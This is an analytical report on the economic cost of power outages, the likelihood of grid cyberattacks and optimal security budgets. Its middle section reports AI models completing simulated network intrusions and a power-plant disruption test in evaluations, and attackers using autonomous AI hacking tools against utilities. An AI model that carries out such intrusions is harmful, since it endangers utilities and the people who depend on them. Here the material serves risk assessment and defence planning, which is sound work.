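Richer households lose proportionately more in a one-day blackout, while poorer households lose more in a long one. Adam Rose, one of the researchers, explains in USC Price School's *New research method provides deeper insights into the cost of power outages* that people with money can leave by car, but people without a car may be unable to leave and lose pay as well.

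Only 12% of households and 22% of small businesses in the area have backup power, compared with 71% of large businesses. Doubling the number of customers with backup power reduces lost output by 11% to 14%. In a 14-day blackout, the avoided loss exceeds the cost of the extra generators by $1.9 billion. The model assumes that anyone who wants to rent a generator can find one, but Larsen and colleagues warn that this may not be true when a whole region needs them. Most backup generators there run on diesel or gasoline, so they also need continued fuel deliveries.

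The business results are less certain than the household ones because few firms answered. The researchers also lacked the computing power to give each of the 38 industries its own coping behavior.

### What a loss of output leaves out

GDP measures what an economy produces, not how well off people are. If a family spends a week in a hotel during an outage while the pipes freeze at home, the hotel and plumber's bills add to GDP but leave the family poorer. In the 14-day ComEd blackout, industry revenue falls by only $8.5 billion, half as much as output does, presumably because such spending is revenue for some businesses.

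Measures of lost output also leave out cold, fear, illness and death. Larsen and colleagues did not count health and safety risks or the pollution from generators. Utilities rarely estimate these costs themselves. Berkeley Lab researchers examined six extreme events, including Hurricane Harvey and wildfires in California, and found that the utilities knew their repair costs but had not tallied the human and social costs, even years later.

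### What recent blackouts cost

On February 25, 2025, a fault in the protection and control systems of one transmission line blacked out more than 90% of Chile's population from mid-afternoon until around midnight. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) measures the effect using card payments and tax records. Transactions fell by about 35% that day, but people made up nearly half the lost spending over the next four days. The loss was $70 million on the day itself and $36 million after the recovery. Dividing these losses by the 32.2 gigawatt-hours of unserved energy gives a value of lost load (VOLL) of $2,170 per MWh before the recovery and $1,118 after it.

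How much of its lost sales a business recovers after an outage depends on what it sells. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant found that car sales fell by 60% and then regained almost all of it, while supermarket sales fell by 25% and regained less than 10%. Payment data captures this recovery better than a survey does, but it misses factory production and the discomfort of a dark evening, so these values are lower than the full cost.

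Two months later, on April 28, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. A Spanish court opened a case on whether a cyberattack was responsible, although Spain's grid operator had ruled one out, according to the German university FAU (2025). The official investigation attributed the blackout to technical problems, namely poor voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting in Spain. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, summarizes the investigation's final report of March 2026.

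Estimates of what the blackout cost Spain differ more than tenfold:

- Under €400 million. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used the bank's own payment data. Household spending fell by 34% that day and by 15% after two days of catching up. Since household spending is about 55% of GDP, the bank's economists put the loss at 8% of one day's output. They assumed that industry, exports and investment were unaffected.
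- Up to €800 million. This was the government's preliminary upper limit, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). Half of it was lost consumer spending and half mostly lost industrial production.
- €1.6 billion. The business lobby CEOE gave this figure and pointed to damaged industrial ovens and refineries that could need a week to restart, according to Deccan Herald's *Post-blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost* (2025).
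- Up to €4.5 billion. The Olive Press (2025) reported this as the most severe estimate. It equals Spain's entire GDP for a day.

The highest figure is not credible, since Spain had power until half past twelve and people later caught up on much of their spending. The bank's figure is too low if factories lost anything. The government's upper limit is probably the best of the four estimates.

None of these figures includes deaths. Officials attributed seven deaths in Spain to the blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared all deaths with the number expected from earlier years, the weather and the season. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300, mainly among women aged 85 and older, and found no clear increase in Portugal. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025)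 had earlier estimated 147 in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, but their range included zero.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency values a statistical life at $12.5 million in its *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023). At that value, 167 deaths represent a loss of about $2.1 billion, more than twice the government's upper limit for the economic loss. This figure may be too high, because Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths over the full week. One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

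### Texas in 2021

The Texas freeze was longer and much deadlier. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021) cites a survey in which 69% of Texans lost power at some point during the week and about 49% had their water disrupted. The state counted 246 deaths, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Of these, 161 were from exposure to extreme cold, 19 were from carbon monoxide poisoning, and 25 occurred because an existing illness got worse, for instance when people could not get dialysis or oxygen. The true toll may be far higher. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate of four or five times the official count, which was 151 at the time.

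Golding and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used the value of lost load (VOLL) to estimate that the Texas outage cost $4.3 billion. The grid operator cut an average of about 14,000 MW for 70.5 hours, leaving roughly 987,000 MWh of demand unserved. The economists valued each lost MWh at $6,733 for firms and $117.60 for households. The household value is less than 12 cents per kWh, about what Texans were paying for electricity, so the estimate counts a family in a freezing house as losing only what it would have spent on power.

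At the Texas grid operator's later survey value of about $35,000 per MWh, the same unserved energy would cost $35 billion. That figure is not reliable either, because the survey did not cover three days without heat. Early estimates of the total economic loss were $80 billion to $130 billion, but they include damage from the cold itself, such as pipes that would have burst even if the power had stayed on. The cost of the outage alone was probably well above $4.3 billion and well below $80 billion, and the evidence does not support a much narrower range.

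### A shutdown caused by an attack: Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021, criminals broke into the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They encrypted files and demanded a ransom. The company shut down the pipeline because it feared the intruders might reach its control systems, and kept it closed for five days. It paid the criminals about $4.4 million, part of which the Justice Department later recovered.

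Fuel differs from electricity because tanks along the route hold several days' supply. But drivers rushed to fill up, and thousands of filling stations ran dry before the tanks would normally have emptied. American Airlines added fuel stops to two long flights from Charlotte. The economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria estimated that gasoline prices in the affected areas rose by only about four cents a gallon on average. Even if the whole East Coast had paid the increase, the total would have been around $5 million a day, mostly a transfer from drivers to sellers.

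This price effect is a poor measure of the damage because it leaves out the hours people spent in queues and the trips they could not make. It is also a poor guide to the effects of a longer shutdown. According to a confidential federal assessment reported by *The New York Times*, buses and other public transport would have had to cut service for lack of diesel after another three to five days. The cost of a pipeline outage may stay low for a week and then rise quickly as stored fuel runs out.

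### The Lloyd's scenario

The largest figures in discussions of grid attacks usually come from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, attackers plant malware in the control rooms of power companies in the northeastern United States and use it to destroy 50 generators. The blackout reaches 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. *Business Blackout* estimates the loss to the US economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in an extreme version with more damage and slower repairs.

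Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible. It was meant to help insurers check whether they could pay the claims after such an event. The consequences follow from an assumed number of generators, so the $243 billion is the cost if this attack happens and is not evidence that it will.

### The values US disaster planners use

Many towns and small utilities cannot afford an economic model. When they apply to FEMA for money to prevent disasters, they can use its standard values for a day without service. These are the values in the agency's 2023 report, in 2022 dollars per person:

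| Service | Lost economic activity | Loss to households | Total per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $165.71 | $33.04 | $199 |
| Drinking water | $64.04 | $74.38 | $138 |
| Wastewater | $65.94 | none | $66 |

A three-day loss of drinking water in a town of 50,000 people would therefore cost about $20.7 million.

To value economic activity, FEMA starts from US output per person per day, which was about $202. It multiplies each sector's share by an importance factor, the fraction of the sector's output that would stop without the service. Education and health care produce $17.54 per person per day and have a factor of 0.80 for electricity, so they contribute $14.03. The factors were published in 1991, when offices and shops depended much less on computers.

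The household figure for electricity comes from old surveys in which people said they would pay an average of $26.27 to avoid a 12-hour outage. FEMA doubled this for a full day, adjusted it for inflation and divided it by 2.5 people per household. The agency doubts that avoiding a full-day outage is worth exactly twice as much as avoiding a half-day one.

FEMA values lost water service using a demand curve, which shows how much people buy at each price. A person normally uses 160 gallons a day, for which the utility charges about $1, and needs 6.6 gallons for drinking and sanitation. FEMA adds up what a person would pay for each gallon between these two amounts, gets $66.26, and then adds $8.12 for bottled water to cover the basic need.

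The $66 figure depends heavily on the price elasticity, the percentage by which water use changes when the price rises by 1%. FEMA uses −0.41. An elasticity of −0.5 would give $23, and −0.3 would give more than $700. Researchers estimate elasticity from ordinary changes in water bills, which provide little evidence about people who have almost no water.

The values also should not be added together. For a blackout that stops a town's water pumps, adding the power and water figures would give a loss of about $230 per person per day in economic activity, which is more than the $202 per person that the economy produces each day.

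FEMA has since raised its value for electricity to $214. In Puerto Rico, Baik and colleagues calculated $322 per person for the first day. They found that FEMA's method overstates the cost of outages there that last 2 to 26 days and understates the cost of longer ones, because it uses the same value for every day.

### The range for one attack

Suppose an attack blacks out the entire ComEd area. The methods above give these costs:

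| Method | One day | 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lost card spending after recovery, at Chile's rate per MWh | $0.3 billion | $3.8 billion |
| The Dallas Fed's average value per MWh | $1.0 billion | $14.6 billion |
| FEMA's $199 per person per day | $1.8 billion | $25 billion |
| Regional economic model | $2.2 billion | $17.1 billion |
| ICE Calculator's 24-hour values | $4.7 billion | $65 billion |

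The highest estimate for the same blackout is about 17 times the lowest. Chile's card data leaves out industry, and the ICE values for a two-week outage exceed everything the area produces. Without these estimates, the range is roughly $1 billion to $5 billion for one day and $15 billion to $25 billion for two weeks.

Deaths add to these losses, and their number depends mostly on the weather. If a January blackout in Chicago killed as many people as Texas officially counted, the deaths would add about $3 billion at FEMA's value of a life. If the true Texas toll was four or five times the earlier count of 151, a Chicago blackout that deadly would add $8 billion to $9 billion. Deaths from a blackout in mild weather might add very little.

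The length of an outage affects its estimated cost more than the choice among the remaining methods does. In the regional model, an attack that keeps the power off for two weeks costs almost eight times as much as one the utility can reverse in a day. Equipment and practice that speed up recovery could therefore be worth as much as measures that keep attackers out.

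## How likely a damaging attack is, and what AI changes

A two-week blackout of the Chicago area might cost $15 billion to $25 billion, but the value of preventing it also depends on how likely it is. For storms, a utility can start from its own records. If four severe ice storms have hit its territory in 40 years, the yearly chance is about 10%. The chance of a damaging cyberattack is much harder to estimate, partly because so few attacks have ever cut power to customers.

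Unlike storms, attackers also choose their targets and adapt. When one utility improves its defenses, some attackers may move on to a neighbor, so the risk to the region falls by less than the risk to that utility. Attackers who work for a government may get into a network and then wait years for a political crisis. A run of quiet years is therefore weaker evidence of safety from cyberattacks than from storms.

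Much of the evidence on the likelihood of attack is secret, because utilities seldom publicize break-ins and governments protect their sources. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, draws partly on classified intelligence, so regulators can read its judgments but cannot check all the evidence behind them. Hackers caused a power cut in Ukraine in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes, but their role became public only 13 months later.

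### The record of attacks

These are the best-known cases in which attackers reached, or tried to reach, the equipment that supplies customers:

| Date | Target | Customers who lost supply | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three regional power distributors in Ukraine | About 225,000 | Up to 6 hours |
| December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's demand | Just over 1 hour |
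| October 2022 | A Ukrainian power company | Not published | Not published |
| December 2023 | A small water scheme in County Mayo, Ireland | About 180 homes | 2 days |
| January 2024 | District heating in Lviv, Ukraine | More than 600 apartment buildings | About 2 days |
| December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar sites and a heat and power plant in Poland | None | None |

The power cuts were short. In 2015, Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Even if every customer had drawn one kilowatt for the full six hours, the unserved energy would have been 1,350 MWh, worth about $27 million at $20,000 per MWh. A utility that no longer practices manual operation might take much longer to recover. Some failed attacks could also have done more damage. Ukrainian officials said that an attack they stopped in April 2022 would have cut off about two million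 people.

The Polish case matters because Poland was not at war. On December 29, 2025, attackers cut the grid operators' communications with wind and solar sites and tried to sabotage a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. Polish officials blamed Russia. Electricity and heat kept flowing, but the attackers damaged some control equipment beyond repair.

No publicly known cyberattack has cut off electricity customers in the United States. The closest case in INL's account is an attack on a Utah power producer, which repeatedly lost contact with its generating sites for five minutes at a time over several hours. Colonial Pipeline itself decided to shut down its pipeline after a cyberattack in 2021.

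The most worrying American cases are intrusions that have caused no outage. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government, got into energy, water, transport and communications networks. In 2024 the agencies said the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years, and they judged that it wanted to be able to disrupt services in a crisis or conflict. One victim was a small municipal utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the intruders stayed for more than 300 days. Such intrusions show that a state has already completed some of the steps that lead to an outage.

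### What a record of zero can show

A record with no outages still puts an upper limit on the probability. If the yearly chance of an outage is p, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a ceiling of about 3 ÷ n when n is large. If the true yearly chance were above that ceiling, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%.

The answer depends on what the analyst counts. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, of which about 170 are investor-owned. For the past ten years, the ceilings are:

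| Unit of counting | Years of experience | Ceiling on the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| One utility of any kind | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| One investor-owned utility | 1,700 | 0.18% |
| The whole country | 10 | 26% |

So the same clean record is consistent with both a tiny risk at the average utility and a one-in-four chance each year of an attack-related outage somewhere in the country. The calculation also assumes that utilities are alike, that attacks on them are unrelated, and that next year will resemble the last ten. The second assumption would fail if a group that already had access to many utilities attacked them on the same day, and the third may fail because of AI.

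### Four steps to an outage

A more flexible method breaks the probability into steps:

Yearly probability = attempts per year × chance of entry × chance of reaching control systems × chance of an outage

Each chance applies only to attacks that got through the step before. Strictly, the product is the expected number of outages per year, but when that number is small it is almost the same as the chance of an outage that year. An analyst must also use the same definition of an attempt throughout. If every automated probe counts, as in Connecticut's million a day, the chance that any one attempt gets in is close to zero.

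It is also better to do the sum separately for each kind of attacker. These figures are invented:

| | Serious attempts per year | Chance of entry | Chance of reaching control systems | Chance of an outage | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 100 | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.04% |
| State-backed team | 1 | 20% | 10% | 8% | 0.16% |

The total is 0.2%. If AI tripled the number of criminal attempts and changed nothing else, the total would rise to 0.28%, because most of the risk comes from the state-backed team. But if AI gave every criminal attempt the state team's chances of success, the expected number of outages would rise to about 0.16 a year, or roughly one every six years. The effect of AI on outages therefore depends much more on whether it helps unskilled attackers with the later steps than on how many attacks it lets them launch.

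The last step also depends on what the attacker wants. Most criminals want to be paid, and blacking out a city would draw police attention. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### More attempts

Of AI's possible effects on attacks, the evidence is strongest for an increase in the number of attempts. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and David Chismon, 2026), a post for NCSC, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers combined cheap AI models with software designed for testing an organization's own defenses. The effects on victims ranged from outages to intruders taking over their systems.

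American agencies describe the same trend. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a November 13 notice, lists energy among the sectors attackers had targeted with one such tool, ARTEX, since August. The FBI found that the tool lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, warns of campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. (The FBI now calls AI "super intelligence," following an executive order.) Days earlier, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some on critical infrastructure organizations, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

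None of these notices includes a count that a regulator could use in the formula. The number of reports may also overstate the growth in attacks. NCSC describes the new tools as noisy and easy to detect, so defenders probably notice a larger share of these attacks than of careful manual ones.

### Easier entry

AI also seems to make entry easier, mainly by finding known weaknesses faster. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new. An error that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The FBI reports that some intruders who used ARTEX gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target.

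Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has about doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Many of these flaws are in software that utilities don't run, so the risk to a utility may have grown by less.

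The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network had no deliberately planted route in, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated enterprise network. It is not a power system, despite its name, so the result is most relevant to a utility's office computers.

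Utilities are also giving attackers more places to enter. INL cites researchers who found about 35,000 solar power management systems reachable from the public internet in June 2025, and others who found more than 145,000 industrial control systems exposed across 175 countries. Utilities' own use of AI may add to the problem. New York's regulators began auditing that use in September (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

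### Reaching the controls and causing an outage

Obscurity has given operational technology some protection, because much of the equipment is old and specialized and few hackers have known how it works. Two sets of tests suggest that this protection is weakening.

In AISI's seven-step Cooling Tower test, a model must disrupt a simulated power plant. IFP (2026), a brief by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that as of March 2026 the best model completed an average of 1.4 steps. In May, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts. IFP cautions that this does not prove that someone with the model could break into a well-secured power plant.

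In October, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes and also moved physical equipment. Booz Allen sells security services and has a reason to publicize such results, but they are consistent with AISI's.

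There is much less evidence about the final step. Operators run the high-voltage grid so that losing any single large line or generator should not cause a blackout, and crews can still switch many substations by hand. An attacker who moves one piece of equipment in a laboratory has not overcome either protection. RUSI, a British defense think tank, published a commentary arguing that if attackers and defenders have similar AI tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, physical operations and insiders. The Booz Allen result suggests that fewer skills may remain niche.

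IFP also describes how an intruder could strain the grid without entering any utility's network, by controlling a large data center's demand for power. Such a data center can drop or resume gigawatts of demand in a fraction of a second, much faster than a factory can. A utility can do little about such an attack with its own security budget, and the four-step formula for a single utility leaves it out.

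### More attempts have not yet meant more outages

The FBI's December notice describes attacks that run from scouting a target to stealing its data, but it does not report that any customer lost electricity, water or gas. Since the rise began in September, no public evidence has linked AI-assisted attacks to a power cut.

A series of computer failures in November shows how easily people can confuse technical faults with cyberattacks. Microsoft's office software went down, US aviation authorities stopped flights nationwide for hours, and customers of several large banks had problems. On November 17, Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the disruptions to cyberattacks or AI. By December officials had attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Agriculture Department did report a cybersecurity incident. Johnson writes that defenders rushing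 to install fixes for flaws that AI had found apparently helped cause some of the outages.

The absence of power cuts is only modestly reassuring, because three months is a short time and intruders may already be waiting inside networks. But it means a regulator should not raise the probability of an outage in proportion to the growth in attacks.

### Will the risk rise quickly?

In its brief, written before June 2026, IFP argued that the added risk to the grid was "likely mere months away". It estimated that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling about every five months, and that freely available models were only a few months behind the best ones. Its prediction that such abilities would spread has held up well, since by autumn attackers were using cheap, openly available models on a large scale.

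NCSC officials, however, wrote in November that good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. If so, AI has made carelessness more dangerous, but careful organizations can still protect themselves, and the right response is the basic work of updating software and limiting access.

Both views can be correct, because preventable attacks still succeed at utilities that haven't taken the steps to prevent them. Faster searching by attackers could greatly raise the chance of entry at small utilities with little money or expertise for security, but may raise it much less at a well-run utility.

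NCSC also does not expect the present situation to last. Its finding that the tools are noisy may not hold if attackers start designing for stealth. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) announced a forecast that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A week after the November post, and on the same day as AISI's test results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Good practice may be enough to stop the autumn's attacks but not attacks using tools built on the models AISI tested.

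IFP's five-month doubling measures growth in ability, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the probability of an outage. Doubling every five months for two years would multiply a yearly risk by about 28, taking it from 0.2% to almost 6%, and nothing in the record of attacks supports such growth.

### Help for defenders, and slow repairs

Defenders have the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with NCSC, describes using AI to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intruders, and automate the response. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Energy Department officials say AI is already helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another.

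But Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable enough. Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders, because a tool that wrongly disconnects a control system might cause the outage it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker's tool that fails 99 times can try again. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) makes the general point that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. The FBI recommends cutting off compromised accounts and systems automatically, which is sensible for an office network, but a utility would need to be much more careful about doing this in a control room.

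Finding flaws also helps only if someone fixes them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws before attackers did. VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4% were fixed. The list may omit some fixes, but the backlog is clearly large.

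After a software maker fixes a flaw, a utility's staff must still test the new version on equipment that runs all day, and they often have to wait for planned maintenance to install it. The Record reported that the NCSC advised preparing for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. The chance of attackers getting in could rise during such a wave, even if the software ends up safer. A utility may therefore benefit more from spending on staff who can test and install updates quickly than on another tool for finding flaws.

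### Methods that produce a number

A regulator who needs a figure can get one from experts, scenarios or insurers' models. Each has serious limits.

In a formal expert elicitation, researchers ask each specialist separately for a low, a middle and a high estimate. They also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the specialists who do well on them. For a grid attack, it makes sense to ask about the four steps separately, since a penetration tester can judge the chance of entry and a protection engineer the chance of an outage. But if the highest estimate for each step is three times the lowest, multiplying the steps makes the highest overall probability 81 times the lowest.

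Ordinary surveys are much less useful. In a 2019 survey by Siemens and the Ponemon Institute, more than half of utility respondents expected an attack on critical infrastructure within a year. Their answers depend on what they counted as an attack, and don't give the probability of an outage.

Official assessments have a similar problem. The NCSC ties its wording to ranges of probability, and its lowest category, a "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5%. A yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 5% would get the same label, although the second justifies 50 times as much spending.

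Scenarios describe one attack in detail and mostly help to estimate its cost, though some include a rough probability. Lloyd's placed its scenario of a 15-state blackout within the range of events that insurers must be able to survive, meaning those expected about once in 200 years, or with a 0.5% chance each year. Lloyd's made that judgment in 2015, when far fewer people could have attempted such an attack.

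Insurers' models simulate thousands of possible years to estimate how large a loss to expect once in 100 or 200 years. They draw on real claims, mostly for ransom demands and data theft. In 2023 the insurance broker Guy Carpenter compared several leading models and found that their estimates of a once-in-200-years loss ranged from about $16 billion to $33 billion, a twofold difference that is small for this subject. But many cyber policies exclude war and failures of public utilities, so the models are of little use for estimating the chance of a long blackout.

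The American record, which has no outages caused by cyberattacks, provides another starting point. Statisticians often count zero observed events as half an event to get a neutral estimate. Half an outage in 1,700 years of combined experience gives a large investor-owned utility about a 0.03% chance of an outage each year. To allow for AI, an analyst might suppose that both the number of attempts and their chance of success have tripled, which multiplies the estimate by nine.

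| Method | Yearly probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record, neutral estimate | 0.03% | Outage at one large US utility |
| Clean record, ceiling | 0.18% | Outage at one large US utility |
| The same two figures, multiplied by nine | 0.3% to 1.6% | Outage at one large US utility |
| Lloyd's scenario | About 0.5% | Blackout across 15 states |
| Clean record, ceiling | 26% | Attack-related outage anywhere in the US |

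The ninefold increase is a guess, and it is probably too high for a well-defended utility. Even so, a range of 0.03% to 1.6% a year seems reasonable for a large utility today. If an outage would cost its customers $2 billion, a program that halves the risk is worth $0.3 million a year at the low end of that range and $16 million at the high end. With so much uncertainty, it can be easier to calculate the program's break-even probability, the probability of an attack at which it pays for itself, and then judge whether the true risk is likely to be higher.

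## How much spending is worth it

A regulator with estimates of the loss and the likelihood still has to choose the size of the budget. That requires comparing programs of different sizes, because even if one program pays for itself, another twice its size might do better, or one half its size might do almost as well.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), two business professors at the University of Maryland, set out the standard way to find the best budget in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their model has four quantities:

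- L is the loss if an attack succeeds.
- v is the probability that an attack succeeds with no extra spending.
- z is the extra spending, on top of whatever the company already does.
- S(z, v) is the probability that remains after the company spends z.

Without extra spending, the expected loss is v × L. Spending z lowers the probability from v to S(z, v), so the net benefit is:

Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

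Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no budget reduces the probability to zero. The company should therefore keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

To get a number, an analyst has to choose a formula for S. The simplest one that Gordon and Loeb use is:

S = v ÷ (αz + 1)

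The number α measures how far the money goes. If z is in millions of dollars and α is 0.2, the first $5 million halves the probability, and halving it again takes another $10 million. The company wants the lowest total of spending and remaining expected loss:

Total cost = z + vL ÷ (αz + 1)

An extra dollar adds one dollar to the first term and takes αvL ÷ (αz + 1)² off the second. These are equal when (αz + 1)² = αvL, which gives the best budget, z*:

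z* = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the best budget is zero.

Gordon and Loeb include the chance of an attack in L and use v only for the chance that an attack succeeds. For a utility, it is simpler to let v be the yearly chance of a successful attack and L the cost of the outage. This formula gives the same answer either way, because v and L enter it only as the product vL.

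### A worked case

The regional model estimates that a three-day blackout of the Chicago area would cost customers $3.7 billion if they had twice as much backup power as they do now. If the chance of an attack that causes this blackout is 1% a year, L is 3,700 and vL is 37, in millions of dollars. With α at 0.2, αvL is 7.4 and its square root is 2.72, so z* is (2.72 − 1) ÷ 0.2, or $8.6 million a year.

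That budget cuts the yearly chance of the blackout from 1% to 0.37% and the expected loss from $37 million to $13.6 million. The first million spent reduces the expected loss by $6.2 million, the ninth by $1.02 million and the tenth by $0.88 million. A 0.37% chance of a $3.7 billion blackout remains, but reducing it further would cost customers more than the reduction is worth to them.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured α for a utility. A 1% chance is near the top of the plausible range for any attack-related outage at a large utility, and a three-day regional blackout should be rarer than a short local one.

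A company can also decide how much to spend without the formula, by considering $1 million at a time. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) works through this for a hypothetical appliance maker with many databases. The company estimates the loss from a breach of each database and the chance of one, then approves another $1 million only if it would reduce the expected loss by at least that much. A regulator could ask a utility to do the same for its control center, substations and office network.

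Small departures from the best budget add little to total cost. If the utility in the Chicago case spent 15% less than $8.6 million, its total cost would rise by only about $0.14 million a year, but the total would rise by almost $15 million if it spent nothing.

### More threat does not always justify more spending

Suppose AI makes attacks twice as likely to succeed, so that v rises from 1% to 2%. The best budget rises by about two thirds, to $14.2 million. It does not double because the formula depends on the square root of the expected loss. The remaining probability also rises, from 0.37% to 0.52%, so customers would pay more and still face a higher risk.

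AI could also weaken the defenses themselves, for example by helping intruders hide from monitoring software. In the formula, this means a lower α.

| Yearly chance before spending | α | Best budget ($ million) | Yearly chance after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 8.6 | 0.37% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.52% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 7.2 | 0.74% |
| 1% | 0.025 | 0 | 1% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 14.2 | 0.52% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 17.2 | 0.74% |
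| 2% | 0.02 | 10.8 | 1.64% |

The utility should spend slightly more when its defenses weaken a little, to make up for the loss, but less when they weaken a lot, because each dollar then achieves so little. At a 1% risk, the best budget peaks at about $9.25 million and falls to zero once α drops below about 0.027. If AI doubles the threat and also makes each dollar of defense a tenth as effective, the best budget is $10.8 million, less than if AI only doubled the threat.

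Gordon and Loeb's second formula, S = v^(αz + 1), makes the point more sharply. Here v has to be the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the 1% needs splitting up. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a serious attempt, and half of such attempts succeed. L is then 2% of $3,700 million, or $74 million, and vL is still $37 million. With α at 0.2, spending $5 million squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. The best budget is:

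z* = ln(αvL × ln(1/v)) ÷ (α × ln(1/v))

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected loss ($ million) | Best budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.0 | 11.8 |
| 75% | 55.5 | 20.2 |
| 85% | 62.9 | 22.0 |
| 90% | 66.6 | 16.1 |
| 95% | 70.3 | 0 |

When an attack has a 95% chance of success, the first $5 million lowers that chance only to about 90%, which saves $3.5 million. Gordon and Loeb compare this to a company trying to keep a planned sale secret when the news is already close to public. They conclude that a firm may do better to protect its moderately vulnerable systems than its most vulnerable ones.

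The two formulas give different results because they make different assumptions about where spending reduces risk most. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) showed that the best budget always rises with vulnerability if an extra dollar removes at least as much risk from a more vulnerable system as from a less vulnerable one. The first formula, v ÷ (αz + 1), meets this condition, but the second, v^(αz + 1), does not. The second formula's assumption may be closer to the truth for a utility with old equipment that its staff cannot update.

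If the best budget for a measure is zero, the measure is a poor way to reduce the risk. The risk may still be unacceptable, so the utility should look for another way to reduce it, such as replacing the equipment or preparing to restore power faster.

### The 37% ceiling and its critics

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that for both of their formulas the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. In the Chicago case that limit is $13.6 million, and the best budget is $8.6 million, or 23% of the expected loss. With the formula v ÷ (αz + 1), the best budget never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

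Lelarge proved that the ceiling applies much more widely, whenever no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Lelarge argues that we can expect this because a company that can choose among independent protections, each of which lets through a certain share of attacks, will buy the best value first.

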